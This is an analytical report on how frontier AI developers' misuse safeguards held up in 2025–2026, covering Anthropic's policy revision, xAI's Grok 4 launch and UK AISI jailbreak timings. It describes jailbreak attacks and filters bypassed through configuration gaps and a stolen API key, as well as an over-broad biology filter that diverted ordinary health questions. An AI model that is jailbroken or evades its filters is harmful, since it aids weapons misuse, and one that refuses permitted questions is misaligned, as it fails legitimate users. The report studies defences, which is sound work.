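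Version 3.0 separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It replaced many of the old requirements with regular risk reports and public goals, on which Anthropic grades its own progress. Karnofsky, who led the drafting, argued that a deadline works best when the goal is "ambitious but achievable". In his view, resistance to jailbreaks had turned out to be such a goal, but protection against the most capable states had not, so requiring it mainly encouraged wishful assessments.

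Karnofsky, one of the people responsible for making the old system work, had started pushing to replace it in February 2025, the month in which Anthropic warned that its next model might need ASL-3. Doubts about binding commitments therefore existed inside the company before the first real test of them. This does not mean that Anthropic took ASL-3 lightly, since Karnofsky considered the filters one of the policy's successes.

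Critics saw the change as a broken promise. The blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* listed commitments that Anthropic had abandoned, including one not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous. One reader replied to Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky acknowledged that Anthropic was responsible for that impression but maintained that it had always been free to revise the policy.

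The criticism matters for judging the 2025 releases because Anthropic's employees had reason to take the deadline seriously only if they believed in it. Karnofsky thought the prospect of embarrassment motivated them enough, and that the old policy had never made people sacrifice every other objective. If he was right, Anthropic was likely to work hard on its safeguards but unlikely to delay a major model for long over incomplete ones.

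### xAI's release of Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released a similarly capable model in the same summer without publishing evidence of comparable preparation. It presented Grok 4 on the evening of 9 July 2025, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025).

| Date | What xAI had published about its safeguards |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | No model card, as Willison noted |
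| 17 July | Still no safety report, according to Fortune (2025) |
| 20 August | A model card describing filters for biological and chemical weapons |
| 19 September | A card for Grok 4 Fast, reporting that the filters "remain deployed" |
| 17 November | A card for Grok 4.1, with a brief account of how xAI trains its filters |

None of these documents gives the date xAI switched the filters on. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that they covered all its products by 20 August, 42 days after launch. xAI may have had them running from the start or added them at any point in those six weeks. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) confirms only that they were still in use in September. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) adds that the company trained its filters on synthetic data and real traffic, and used Grok to generate attacks.

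xAI had good reason to want filters on the first day. On the text questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, Grok 4 scored 60 per cent through the API and 71 per cent in the web version, compared with 22.1 per cent for human experts. xAI acknowledged that the model's biology capabilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines", but still judged the overall risk of malicious use to be low with its mitigations in place.

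xAI's August filters nominally covered more than Anthropic's first classifiers, since they included chemical weapons. But xAI published no recall or precision figures for the filters and no results from tests with human attackers. It reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1 per cent of harmful requests in its refusal tests, even with jailbreaks. Those tests covered crime in general and used a fixed set of attacks.

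Anthropic and OpenAI look well prepared compared with xAI. Both published detailed evidence about their safeguards at launch, including some that was unflattering. Competition did not force them to publish it, since xAI was able to launch a leading model without doing so. Grok 4 came out eight days before ChatGPT agent and may have been the kind of release that OpenAI's clause about competitors was written for, but OpenAI still kept its filters.

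### Anthropic's release pause in 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had held back models because its filters were not good enough, something none of the three developers reported doing in 2025. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic had found that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

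This pause is separate from the six-week delay that Amodei announced at the same time, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described as a delay in training. A training delay gives a company more time before it has a dangerous model. A release pause compares more directly with 2025 because the company already has the model and is losing sales while it works on the safeguards.

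The pause weakens the argument that competition makes such delays impossible. Nine months earlier, Karnofsky had written that a policy like Anthropic's would not lead any leading AI company to slow its development significantly on its own. That may still be true, since a company can pause a release without slowing development much. But Anthropic did accept a commercial cost to improve its filters, after it had dropped its general commitment to delay releases until its safeguards were ready.

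Anthropic's circumstances had also changed since May 2025. The models were far more capable, and Amodei referred to misuse in general, so the weakness may have concerned cyberattacks more than biology. Amodei (2026) also argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that setting an example for the industry works better for the company in the lead. Such a company can usually wait a few weeks without falling behind, whereas waiting to release Claude Opus 4 would have carried a greater risk of that for Anthropic.

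## How the safeguards held up after release

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, provides the broadest outside evidence on safeguards after the summer of 2025. The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it attacked, including systems released as late as October 2025, but it also reported that some systems had become much harder to break.

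### Ten minutes and seven hours

The institute timed how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. The jailbreak had to make a model reliably comply with requests its developer had trained it to refuse. The experts needed 10 minutes for one system and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later.

In the first case the expert found and applied a publicly known weakness, but in the second the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. Because the ratio compares these two different tasks, a developer could achieve much of the increase by blocking jailbreaks that are already public. Blocking them is still very useful, because novices are the people most likely to depend on them. The institute expected a novice to need far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack.

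For a skilled attacker, 7 hours is one working day in a project that may take months. It is less than the 27 hours testers needed on average to defeat Anthropic's earlier classifiers, although the institute's experts may have been more skilled or had better access. The institute measured only whether the model complied, and warned that an answer might be wrong or useless to a novice.

The institute named neither system. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the increase as happening "between model generations", which could suggest two successive models from one company, but the institute itself refers only to two leading systems. The institute credited recent progress to OpenAI's safety training, Anthropic's classifiers and faster repairs at several companies, so the 40-fold figure can't be attributed to either company.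 If the two systems came from different companies, the figure partly measures how much those companies differed.

Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. Within a single system, the institute often found it much easier to get help with other kinds of misuse than with biological misuse. More capable models were not noticeably more robust, and the institute concluded that the effort a company put into its defences mattered most.

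### Outside tests in 2026

On 17 February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. By late October the institute had not posted a second trends report, so there is no later figure to compare with the 7 hours.

For a July 2026 comparison, FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up to an estimated $14,000.

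These results reflect poorly on Google's safeguards, but they are only indirect evidence about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Google DeepMind may have protected Deep Think differently, and its usage limits would have slowed an attacker. The cheapest Gemini jailbreak may also have concerned cyberattacks instead of biology. But FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weaker models, across every kind of weapon it tested. It also reported that other developers already used defences against all of these attacks, so known remedies were available to Google.

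### Anthropic's forecast after nine months

Anthropic had forecast that a strong, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most 10–20% of days. In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic reported that it knew of no such jailbreak since the launch. The companies it paid to monitor private forums had not found one either, but Anthropic acknowledged that they might not have had access to the right forums.

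The forecast has held so far, but nine months without a known case is statistically compatible with a true average of up to about four cases a year. At that rate, Anthropic would have to notice and fix each jailbreak within 18 days to meet the looser version of the forecast, and within 9 days to meet the stricter one.

Repairs were slower than that forecast assumed. In May 2025 Anthropic estimated that a quick repair would take one to ten days. It reported in February that the jailbreaks found by its bounty participants and outside testers "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". It did not say how long the repairs took, and it was still working on the most recent jailbreak. These jailbreaks were private, so they do not count against the forecast, but the delays matter because Anthropic's case for tolerating occasional failures depended on prompt repair.

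Anthropic had cut back another layer of safeguards. Its October 2024 plan for ASL-3 had four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of past traffic, and jailbreak detection followed by rapid repair. The safeguards plan it published in May 2025 still included the slower monitoring, with "more powerful offline classifiers" to find jailbreaks. By February 2026 the company had "de-emphasized" this monitoring because the results were not actionable enough. Anthropic therefore relied more on the real-time classifiers than it had planned. It had also weakened one of its ways of detecting jailbreaks in use, which makes its report of no known public jailbreaks slightly less reassuring.

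Anthropic relied more on its bug bounty, which had averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025. The top reward rose from $25,000 to $45,000. But the blogger thezvi (2026), after reading Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, concluded in *Anthropic Risk Report* that UK AISI was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. If so, a month with few bounty findings is weak evidence that a stronger team would also find few.

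People tried to misuse the models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. According to a WDBO news report, these included attempts by unnamed actors to get help with research that could have led to biological weapons. The cases include only attempts that Anthropic detected, so they don't show how many it missed.

### Eleven months without filters

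The most serious lapse that Anthropic disclosed was that the platforms where contractors rate and test its models had no classifiers for eleven months. The gap began with the first ASL-3 deployment, so the safeguards were not fully in place at launch.

According to The Next Web's account of the August risk report, a setting meant for internal use switched off the blocking and kept the traffic out of every review system. Many of the vendors that vetted the contractors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat models. Anthropic thought an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

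After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during the period.

| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number |
|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate red-teaming by others | 378 |
| Remaining | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. Their shortness offers only limited reassurance, because the contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each and someone could have spread a project over many short conversations. The check of every message is better evidence, if Claude Sonnet 5 could recognise a disguised request.

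The lapse is hard to reconcile with the Deployment Standard's criterion on trusted users, because the vetting was inadequate and nobody was reviewing the traffic. That criterion was in force for the first nine months of the gap. Anthropic's public log of policy updates listed no breach of ASL-3 in its entries up to 26 May 2026, though it had once recorded tests that finished three days late.

Anthropic had a check that might have caught the problem. It regularly sent identical test prompts to its own platform and to the Amazon and Google clouds to confirm that the classifiers blocked the same content on all three. But it had not counted the contractor platforms as places where misuse could occur. In August it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely.

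In a second incident involving contractors, a few of them exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no classifier blocking biological content. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off their access within 90 minutes.

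Both incidents support thezvi's view that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have bypassed them. UK AISI had found the same kind of fault at OpenAI in 2025, where some configurations let content bypass the filters. Retraining a classifier doesn't fix this kind of fault, because the content never reaches the classifier.

Anthropic allowed some of the unfiltered access intentionally. By February 2026, one large life sciences company could exempt up to 10,000 users from the classifiers, and a few hundred other users had exemptions. Anthropic also offered unfiltered models to US government users with security clearances, on isolated networks. Until 19 November 2025, it exempted large organisations as a whole. It then began limiting exemptions to employees who needed them, which left fewer exempt accounts to steal.

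The Next Web wrote in August 2026 that none of Anthropic's rivals had published anything comparable about their own safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have had fewer lapses or just disclosed fewer, so Anthropic's longer list of known failures does not show that its safeguards were worse.

### How long the launch-day gaps stayed open

Developers have since partly or fully fixed several weaknesses from the 2025 launches. Where a developer gave no date for a fix, the table shows the longest the weakness could have lasted, based on the first evidence of a change.

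| Gap at launch | Evidence of repair | Time open |
|---|---|---|
| No further outside attack on OpenAI's filters after the last repairs to ChatGPT agent | UK AISI attacked the same filters on GPT-5 by 7 August 2025 | Up to 21 days |
| Anthropic exempted large organisations as a whole | Individual exemptions from 19 November 2025 | 181 days |
| Anthropic's classifiers had not withstood universal jailbreaks in testing | Second-generation results, January 2026 | About 8 months |
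| Anthropic's limits on outbound data were "preliminary" | The word was gone by February 2026 | Up to 9 months |
| OpenAI had no trusted access for biology | Selected customers from 16 April 2026, eligible organisations worldwide from 11 September | 273 days, then 421 |
| No classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms | Fixed in April 2026 | About 11 months |
| No real-time filter for chemical weapons on Claude Opus 4 | Filters on Claude Fable 5, by June 2026 | Up to about 13 months |

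UK AISI found another jailbreak after the quickest of these changes. The table leaves out any fixes the developers didn't announce.

### Chemistry and cyberattacks

In May 2025, Anthropic launched filters that covered only biological weapons, and it explained this choice in February 2026. It thought chemical weapons were less likely to cause harm on the scale of a pandemic, because an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic total, which would give the authorities chances to intervene. This is a good reason to build the biology filter first. But the threshold that triggered ASL-3 also included chemical weapons, and Anthropic could have given its reasoning when it launched the filters.

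By June 2026, Anthropic's filters covered more subjects. Claude Fable 5 rerouted questions about biological and chemical research and cybersecurity to an earlier Opus model, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Anthropic may have added chemistry to its filters before then. Its obligation for nuclear and radiological weapons also changed, because the corresponding threshold in its February 2026 policy covers only chemical and biological weapons.

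In the model's system card, Anthropic described breaking its cyber filters as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". According to DIGIT, Amazon researchers soon got round them, and restrictions on access to the model followed. A wider filter has to work in more subjects, and success in biology does not guarantee success in the others.

### Cheaper and stronger classifiers

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which announced the January 2026 results, says the earlier classifiers were weak partly because they judged prompts and answers separately. A harmful answer can look harmless when read without the question.

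The new system checks both together, in two stages. First, a detector called a probe examines the model's internal calculations. This takes very little extra computing power because the model has to perform those calculations anyway. If the probe flags an exchange, a more powerful classifier checks it, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block it. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing power but does not affect the user, so Anthropic can make the probe very sensitive.

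| | Research system, early 2025 | Second generation, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing power | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Harmless traffic refused | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter | 0.05% |

The later refusal rate, measured over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, is about 87 per cent lower than the earlier increase. These savings also matter for safety, because a company has less reason to narrow or switch off a filter that costs little and rarely annoys customers.

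The evidence on robustness is more mixed. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in about 695,000 on its predecessor. If the new system had been no better, the expected number of discoveries, λ, and the chance of finding at most one would have been

$$\lambda = 198{,}000 \times \frac{13}{695{,}000} \approx 3.7, \qquad P = e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda) \approx 0.12$$

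If the attempts were independent, a result this good would therefore occur by chance about 12 per cent of the time. The results on universal jailbreaks are more convincing. Testers had found four for the predecessor but none for the new system in more than 1,700 hours. The comparison is inexact because the four earlier jailbreaks needed only half the detail of an unguarded answer to count, while Cunningham and colleagues describe the new result in terms of fully detailed answers. They also published their result before UK AISI announced its automated technique in February, so it does not show whether the new system could withstand that technique.

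### Fewer false alarms and access for researchers

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent them to a less capable model. This was the opposite of its approach with Claude Opus 4, where it could have used a similar interim measure for chemistry questions.

The broad filter diverted ordinary health questions, which frustrated users. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that had reduced these diversions by about 85 per cent in tests. Anthropic argued that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. If a filter is unfinished at launch, making it broad is safer because its mistakes mostly inconvenience legitimate users. A good filter is still necessary, and in November Anthropic paused the general release of new models because its misuse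 classifiers were still not good enough.

After the August change, Fable 5 still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it remained unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets vetted professionals use some of its other models with looser biology filters.

Researchers waited longer for an alternative from OpenAI, although OpenAI acknowledged that its standard safeguards could create "high friction" for some of them. GPT-Rosalind, a separate biology model, only partly met the need because OpenAI had originally promised less restricted versions of its general models.

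OpenAI now offers vetted organisations a separate access tier for its mainline models through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Applicants must provide extra information about their organisation and what they plan to do. It is unclear when this tier opened, but by OpenAI's account the programme was still unfinished a year after the launch of ChatGPT agent.
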